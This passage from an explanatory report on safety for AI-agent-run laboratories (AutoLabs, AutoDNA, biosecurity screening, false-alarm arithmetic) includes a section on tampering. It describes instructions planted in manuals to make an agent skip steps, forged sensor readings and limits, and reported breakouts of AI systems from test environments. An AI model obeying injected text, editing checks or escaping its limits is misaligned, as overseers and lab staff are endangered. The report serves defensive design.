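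Panapitiya and colleagues tried two kinds of self-check. In the *guided* check, a model goes through specific questions about units, delays, plates, solvents and transfers. In the *unguided* check, o3-mini reviews the whole protocol for any mistake, up to five times.

| | Guided check | Unguided check |
|---|---|---|
| What it mainly corrected | Missing steps and steps in the wrong order | Wrong chemical amounts |
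| Size of the improvement | More correct steps in most configurations | Errors in amounts fell by 37% in one group and by more than half in the others |
| New problem | Extra water additions in one group | Extra water additions more widely |

The extra steps split one addition of water into several. The total was often still correct, so the researchers class these steps as inefficient, not chemically wrong. On real equipment, though, each extra addition is another chance of failure. If a pump delivers too little water once in 100 additions, splitting one addition into five raises the chance of at least one short dose from 1% to about 5%.

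Errors also remained after checking. The best configuration had a normalised error in chemical amounts of about 0.03, so the typical error was about 3% of the range of correct amounts. Because the measure combines errors of every size, a low score can include a large error. A protocol with 99 perfect amounts and one, such as the catalyst, that was wrong by 30% of the range would also score 0.03.

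Models often left out steps that the request did not mention. For example, they omitted a required cooling step about half the time when the description did not mention it, but almost never when it did. The one expert who worked with the system corrected many mistakes but overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. Another expert might have caught more. A precondition such as "the plate is below 30 °C before the arm picks it up" would catch the missing cooling step every time, if someone had written it.

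All five experiments ran in the robot's simulation mode, which checks the instructions without moving the arms. Only the two simplest ran on the robot itself.

### Should the safety model be inside or outside the agent?

One view is that safety has to sit in separate software that people can inspect, because a language model's errors are unpredictable. The design of *AutoLabs* partly supports this. The robot's limits are in the prompt, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt cannot guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations. The lead author told R&D World in July 2026 that the models tended to lose track of their original instructions as a conversation grew. Partly for this reason, his team split the work among several agents, each with its own starting instructions. They used ordinary rule-based code for the final translation into robot commands, and found that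 it could produce the files reliably.

The errors are partly predictable. The *AutoLabs* mistakes fell into four recurring types: unnecessary additions of solvent, wrong volumes from diluted stocks, missing processing steps and inconsistent units. Engineers can write a check for each type, but they cannot predict which run will contain a mistake, so there is good reason to run the checks every time.

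Separate software can still return wrong answers if its input is incorrect or incomplete. One *AutoLabs* tool calculates the concentration of a solution from its name. The agent entered "ammonia" when the bottle held 28% ammonia, and the tool returned the wrong concentration. Moving a calculation or a rule into code makes it repeatable, but the code will also repeat a wrong answer whenever it receives the same bad input.

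One argument against relying on hand-written models is that they miss things a general reasoner would notice. For example, if the liquid in vessel 7 should be colourless but turns brown, every precondition still passes if the state record has no entry for colour. Existing systems do have such gaps. RABIT at first caught only half of the unsafe programs in its main test, and *LabGuard* had no suitable type of check for 23% of its unsafe situations.

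It is less clear that current models would fill the gap. At Genentech, Claude saw the effects of foam but mistook them for a software problem. In *LABSHIELD*, models underestimated many dangers that people recognised from the same images. These benchmarks also cannot settle the question, because they mark answers against a list of hazards that someone has to write. An agent that noticed a real danger missing from that list would lose marks for it.

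Berman and colleagues' tests are the most relevant here because they included new arm tasks that the specialised policy could not do. The better models helped on those tasks, but on familiar ones they replaced good movements with worse ones. Applied to safety, this suggests that an agent should be able to add a warning that the explicit model lacks, but not to overrule a refusal.

### The agent proposes and the software can refuse

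*LabEvolver* and the software in the Toronto study already divide the work this way. The agent chooses experiments freely, but a program must test each command before it reaches the equipment. Berman and colleagues similarly call for clear limits on physical access, so that a system can affect some objects while software blocks it from others.

Adding the agent's warnings gives four cases.

| The agent | The explicit model | What happens |
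|---|---|---|
| Proposes an action and has no concern | Allows it | The action runs |
| Proposes an action and has no concern | Refuses it | Nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can replan |
| Notices something odd | Would allow the action | The equipment goes to its planned safe state, and the software takes a new measurement or calls a person |
| Notices something odd | Refuses the action | Nothing runs, and the software reports both problems |

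The third row covers the brown liquid. The agent might ask for the reagent pump to stop while the stirrer and cooling stay on. A chemist could then investigate and, if the colour change signals decomposition, add a colour check to the explicit model so that the next run doesn't depend on the agent noticing the change again. The explicit model also has to check the agent's request to stop, because switching off the incubator or the stirrer can do harm.

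False alarms limit how often the agent can use this power. Suppose the bench runs 200 actions a day, and 1 in 1,000 involves a serious hazard that no rule covers. If the agent notices 60% of these hazards and also raises an alarm for 5% of harmless actions, it will produce about ten false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every eight days. With more than 80 false alarms for each correct one, people would probably start to ignore them all.

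A simple second check makes the arrangement more practical. The agent's first warning could trigger a balance reading, a closer photograph or a short wait, and the software would call a person only if the problem remained. Laboratories could also reserve warnings for the moments before irreversible actions, such as starting the reagent pump. Both methods reduce interruptions, though a second photograph may lead to the same mistake as the first.

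### From test scores to accidents

A quiz score is not a failure rate on equipment. The questions in a benchmark are mostly about hazards, whereas most commands in a working laboratory are harmless. The expected number of accidents a day also depends on how often hazards arise and on what else would catch a mistake:

accidents per day = actions per day × share with a serious hazard × share the agent misses × share that other protections miss

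Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and misses 23% of dangerous situations, Gemini 3 Pro's figure in *LABSHIELD*, and that interlocks and other protections fail to catch 10% of those the agent misses.

| Share of actions with a serious hazard | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 years |

The same test score could mean an accident every three weeks or every six years. The calculation also assumes that real hazards are as hard for the agent as the ones in the test, and that its mistakes are unrelated to failures of the other protections.

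Simulated results need a different correction, for mismatches between the simulator and real equipment. *SafeLab* checked its simulator by replaying 50 recorded movements on physical equipment. The safety result matched the simulation in 43 of the 50 (86%), which is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 73% and 94%. The other seven matter most if the simulation marked a movement as safe and it caused a real spill, which could reach a hotplate. A simulated spill that does not happen on the bench only wastes some training. The replays were also *open-loop*, meaning that the robot repeated fixed movements without reacting to what it saw, so they tested the simulator's physics but not how a policy would respond if a vessel slipped.

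A laboratory can collect more relevant evidence by letting the agent watch real runs without controlling anything. Software would log each warning the agent would have raised and each action it would have chosen, and staff would compare these with what happened. Serious hazards will be rare in these runs, so staff would have to stage some, such as a spill with dyed water or a missed pick with an empty vessel. Some of the staged hazards should be in neither the explicit model nor the agent's instructions, since those are the cases where a general reasoner is supposed to help.

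## What safe operation leaves out about the experiment itself

An experiment can satisfy every rule about the equipment and still do harm. Its product may be toxic, the person who requested it may want to hurt someone, or its data may be wrong and mislead whoever relies on them. On the example bench, the checks on doors, volumes and temperatures would pass even if vessel 7 contained a poison at the end.

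Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their Toronto system. They describe its checks as "operational rather than chemical" because the checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether the proposed experiment is hazardous. The gap mattered little in their study because people had designed and prepared the samples, but it matters more when agents also decide what to make.

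### AutoDNA

At AutoDNA, the laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a user types a request in ordinary language, and six agents, described in a 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues, plan and run the experiment. A planner designs the procedure, a literature agent looks up published methods, and another agent suggests improvements when results are poor. A reagent manager tracks the stock so that the planner can drop any procedure that needs something the laboratory lacks. A programming agent then writes the instrument code, and an execution agent schedules it, runs it and reports the results.

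The programming agent first uses each instrument's manual to write short descriptions of what the instrument can do. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, these are "set temperature" and "start". Using these descriptions, the agent wrote working code for a robot arm, pipettes, a thermal cycler and a fluorescence reader, whereas without them it wrote only vague pseudocode that no instrument could run.

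In the longest demonstration, the agents encoded a sentence in 78 short DNA strands, built the strands one letter at a time, sequenced them and decoded the sentence. In the preprint, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 operations on 25 instruments. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that the version *Nature* published on 4 November 2026 involved 11,382 operations and again recovered the data without errors. At the preprint's pace, that many operations would take about 200 hours.

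People restocked and serviced the machines. They also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). A user with no expertise therefore still relies on other people's expertise.

### Why operational safety is not biosecurity

AutoDNA runs generated code in a simulation before sending it to the instruments. The simulation can catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the machine. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* also lists program checks, instrument status tracking and scheduling. All of these would work equally well for a harmless DNA sequence and a dangerous one.

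Biosecurity means preventing people from obtaining or using biological materials to cause harm. Turner quotes James Zou's commentary on the *Nature* paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou considers it a key safeguard to screen proposed experiments before they run. The 2025 preprint describes checks on reagents, code and instruments, but no screening for biological misuse.

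The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks is more broadly concerned that people who start an AutoDNA experiment are then no longer involved and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, responded that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

It matters a great deal when people give that authorisation. At ten seconds each, approving all 11,382 operations would take almost 32 hours, and most of the requests would be to move a tube or draw up liquid. A reviewer would learn more from the original request, the DNA sequence and the planned quantity. It would make sense to approve these before synthesis starts, and to pause for approval again if the agents change them.

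The *Nature* paper does not establish that novices can use AutoDNA for dangerous biological work, or measure how much it might help them. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without manipulating cells or animals. In the preprint, AutoDNA and manual methods identified the same samples as positive in a genetic test, which is good evidence about how well the machines work. To measure the benefit to novices, researchers would have to compare how beginners do on a harmless task with and without the system.

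Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, told the trade magazine GEN that AI appears relatively unlikely to escape its constraints and cause physical harm, for instance by making a virus, because it would still need a human accomplice to manufacture and release the virus. His argument is reasonable for an AI system acting alone, but less reassuring about a person who deliberately uses one to cause harm. The risk from such a person depends partly on how much skilled work the laboratory takes over, and AutoDNA already automates some of it.

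### Hazards that appear only in the whole plan

Most steps in a dangerous experiment also appear in harmless ones. Chemists mix, heat and filter in nearly everything they make, so a checker that examines one command at a time may find nothing wrong. The hazard can depend on what the steps produce together, or on what happened in an earlier experiment.

Two experiments that are each safe alone can be dangerous if they share a waste bottle. On Monday, an agent empties leftover hydrochloric acid into the bottle. On Tuesday, another agent adds leftover bleach. The bottle has plenty of room, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Software that starts a new record for each experiment cannot detect the problem.

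Quantities can build up in the same way. Suppose the example bench makes a compound that is stable in small amounts but can explode if someone stores more than 25 g together. Each run makes 3 g, and the agent has planned 12 runs. Every run stays within the limits on volume and temperature, but the ninth brings the total to 27 g.

The remedy resembles the one for the two pumps. If *P* is the amount already in storage and *q* is the amount the next run will make, the software checks that

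*P* + *q* ≤ 25

and refuses the ninth run. In principle, any hazard that depends on history can become an ordinary invariant like this one, once the state includes the relevant history. In practice, someone has to know which history matters. It is also better to check all 12 runs before the first one starts, because a chemist can then reduce the batch size or arrange to use up the compound as the bench makes it.

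A checker for whole plans therefore needs more information than one for equipment.

| Information | Why the checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Materials, including waste and likely impurities | Two harmless materials may react to form a dangerous one |
| Intended product and likely by-products | The product may be toxic, explosive or legally restricted |
| Quantities | A safe research sample may be dangerous in bulk |
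| History across runs | Earlier products and leftovers may still be in the laboratory |
| Who requested the work, and why | The same procedure can have a legitimate or a harmful purpose |

The intended product is probably the hardest of these to establish, because no sensor can detect it before the reaction happens. The agent can declare what it intends to make but may be mistaken, so separate software or a chemist should check whether the listed materials would plausibly produce that product. A laboratory's own history also omits work done elsewhere.

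Some hazards arise because an agent omits a step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models, AI models that monitor other agents, mainly look for forbidden actions. An agent could make a toxic compound without breaking any rule, then finish without labelling the vial. The software needs a list of required steps and should keep the run open until the agent has completed them.

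### Screening experiments and checking users

Some early chemistry agents already screened requests. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes an agent that looks up a molecule's registry number whenever someone asks how to make it. If the number is on international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, the agent stops. A lookup like this is easy to inspect and test, but it covers only the substances on the lists.

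For other substances, something has to judge the hazard. Nanowerk (2025) describes SciGuard, a separate agent that considers the user's intent, safety databases and regulations before it allows an answer. SciGuard can cover more requests than a list, but users can lie about their intent. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) warns that a language model alone may not classify the hazards of a new structure consistently, and recommends basing the classification on outside evidence.

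*Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes two features that are relevant to whole plans. CLAIRify restricts the order of steps in a synthesis, and SciGuard has a long-term memory. Such a memory could help connect requests that look harmless separately, if it covers the right people and projects.

A more recent proposal is El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent from June 2026. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to assess hazards before a researcher approves a campaign's limits. This timing is sensible because nothing has run yet and the researcher can still change the plan. They have not tested the combination, so it is unknown how many hazardous campaigns it would catch.

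DNA suppliers can compare the sequences customers order with known dangerous ones. Stuff reports that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, recommended better screening of DNA synthesis. But a laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA does, doesn't send its sequences to a supplier, so it needs its own check before synthesis starts. The strands in the preprint were only eight letters long, far too short to be a gene.

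Laboratories can also reserve some decisions for people. Cong recommends telling agents that any action not stated in the protocol needs human approval, and gives editing a human gene as an example of an action whose risks people should judge. Since a prompt can't block an action, a firmer safeguard would be for the laboratory's software to block listed types of experiment until a named person approves them. The agent requesting an experiment should not classify it, since a wrong label would let the experiment skip approval.

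Identity checks address a different part of the problem. *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes Tessa Alexanian, who says that getting started with a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that customers submit remotely, is more like having to "establish a client relationship" than opening an account. This gives staff a chance to find out who the customer is and what the work is for. The protection partly comes from how inconvenient these services still are, so it could weaken as they become easier to use.

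Stuff also describes a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative to restrict access to each biological AI tool according to the risk it poses. A laboratory could do the same with experiments, letting any registered student run a routine test but only trained staff work with hazardous materials. But identity checks can't reveal that a trusted user has bad intentions or has lent someone a password.

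Many of these measures would prevent accidents too. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that tracking dangerous materials and controlling who can reach them make theft harder and keep untrained people away. A laboratory that already records what is in each vessel has part of what it needs to prevent both theft and accidents.

There is much less evidence about how well screening works than about how it might work. Turner argues that tests should cover the complete system, with agents that can act, not just write text, and should measure whether screening identifies prohibited experiments before they run. Counting refusals is not enough because, as *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* points out, a low completion rate could mean that the safeguards worked or that the agent failed at the task. A useful test would therefore include harmless experiments that the system should complete.

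### Tampering with readings, limits and instructions

The earlier calculations about faulty sensors and missed hazards covered only accidental errors. Someone who wants a dangerous command to pass can choose a false value that lets it through, and can defeat several checks at once by editing a record they all use.

| What someone changes | Example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor reading | The thermometer value says 60 °C when the powder is at 95 °C | The software allows more heating |
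| A limit | The maximum changes from 80 °C to 180 °C | A command to heat to 150 °C passes |
| The contents of a vessel | The record lists bleach as water | The software allows acid into the vessel |
| A document | A false manual gives the wrong maximum temperature | An agent copies the wrong limit into the device description |

A document can mislead the agent directly, for example with a sentence that tells AI systems to skip a step, although separate software should still block a command that breaks a rule. But if an agent writes device descriptions from manuals, as AutoDNA's programming agent does, a false statement in a manual can end up in the software meant to check the agent. Laboratories should verify what a document says and never treat its text as permission to act.

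According to *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, earlier tests of general agents showed that inserted instructions and false information stored in tools can compromise agents during long tasks. Those tests did not involve laboratory equipment, so they do not measure how often these attacks would succeed in a real laboratory.

The records need protection from outside attackers, users, other programs and the agent itself. GEN cites the summer's breakouts of advanced AI systems from their test environments as a reminder that AI sometimes exceeds its limits. Honest staff can also weaken a record, as when the Toronto researcher's higher injection limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

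A laboratory can set rules for who may change each record. Sensors should write readings, and the agent should only be able to read them. Only an authorised person should be able to change a limit or an approval, and the software should compare the limit in use with the approved copy before each run. The log should be kept on a computer that the agent cannot control, and it should accept new entries but not edits, so that a correction is added as a new entry and the old one stays visible.

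Physical cross-checks can reveal some false readings. For example, the 500-watt heater described earlier should warm its 500 g of water by about 57 °C in four minutes. If the thermometer shows a rise of only 20 °C, at least one of the records is wrong and the heater should stop. The check does not help if both records pass through the same computer and an attacker changes them together. A thermal cut-out with its own sensor and no network connection would still work.

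### When wrong data become dangerous

Suppose the 80 °C limit for the powder came from an automated experiment whose thermometer read 10 °C too high, so the powder decomposes at 70 °C. Any laboratory that uses the published value can enforce its limit perfectly and still decompose the powder. Bad data can cause similar harm in a dose calculation or a medical test, long after the equipment that produced them has stopped.

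Running the equipment correctly does not guarantee good data. When AutoDNA's programming agent wrote code for a genetic test, it left out a step that transferred reagent. It used the instrument descriptions to find and correct the mistake. Otherwise, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells, making the test useless even though the equipment would not have been damaged.

Even a correct procedure can give an imperfect product. In Wu and colleagues' preprint, each step that added a letter to a DNA strand worked 97.7% of the time on average, so only about 83% of the strands were complete after eight steps. An error-correcting letter in each strand helped protect the stored sentence, but a laboratory that used the strands for something else would need to measure the defects and allow for them.

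The Toronto campaign shows how much checking a simple ranking can require. Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. The agent flagged the other two as possible failed transfers instead of wrongly recording them as reactions that produced nothing. It also could not judge a reaction by how much starting material was used up, because the hypochlorite-based systems used up nearly all of it but made little dye.

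Identifying the dye took several kinds of evidence. Three chemists reviewed the agent's interpretation, and the researchers made a reference sample of the dye, which gave the same signals. In the weakest wells, the agent noticed signs of an impurity that overlapped with the dye, so it reported those amounts as upper limits. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) recommends such caution, since the same measurement can fit several explanations and an agent may settle on one too early.

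Liu and colleagues did not rank the three next-best systems against one another, because each produced about 7–8% as much dye as the winner and the differences between them were no larger than the measurement uncertainty of about 13%. They also tested each condition in only one well, so an error in preparing that well could look like an effect of the chemistry. Repeating the best and worst conditions in fresh wells would be an easy way to check for such errors.

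Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a larger dispute over results from Berkeley's A-Lab. The lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Safety checks such as door sensors and temperature limits could not have settled either question.

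Before anyone acts on a result, the laboratory should be able to trace it to a particular sample, confirm that the instrument was calibrated, and show that the controls behaved as expected. AEGIS's contamination rules help protect the controls, but someone still has to check the control results and reject the run if they are wrong. Software can enforce part of this by marking a result as provisional until the sample, calibration and control records are complete.

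The record must also describe what happened, which may differ from the plan. In one AutoDNA test, a heater was busy, so the agents moved a reaction to a thermal cycler and rewrote the code. This saved time, but a record of only the original plan would show the wrong instrument. Liu and colleagues list a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent decisions and human interventions as future work.

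Such details also affect whether anyone can repeat an experiment. Cong told GEN that irreproducible results often result from a skipped step, a different protein or a different temperature. An accurate log also helps after a fault. If staff discover that a thermal cycler ran 3 °C too hot for a week, they can use the log to identify the 40 of that week's 500 samples that went through it, then withdraw and repeat those 40 results instead of treating all 500 as suspect.
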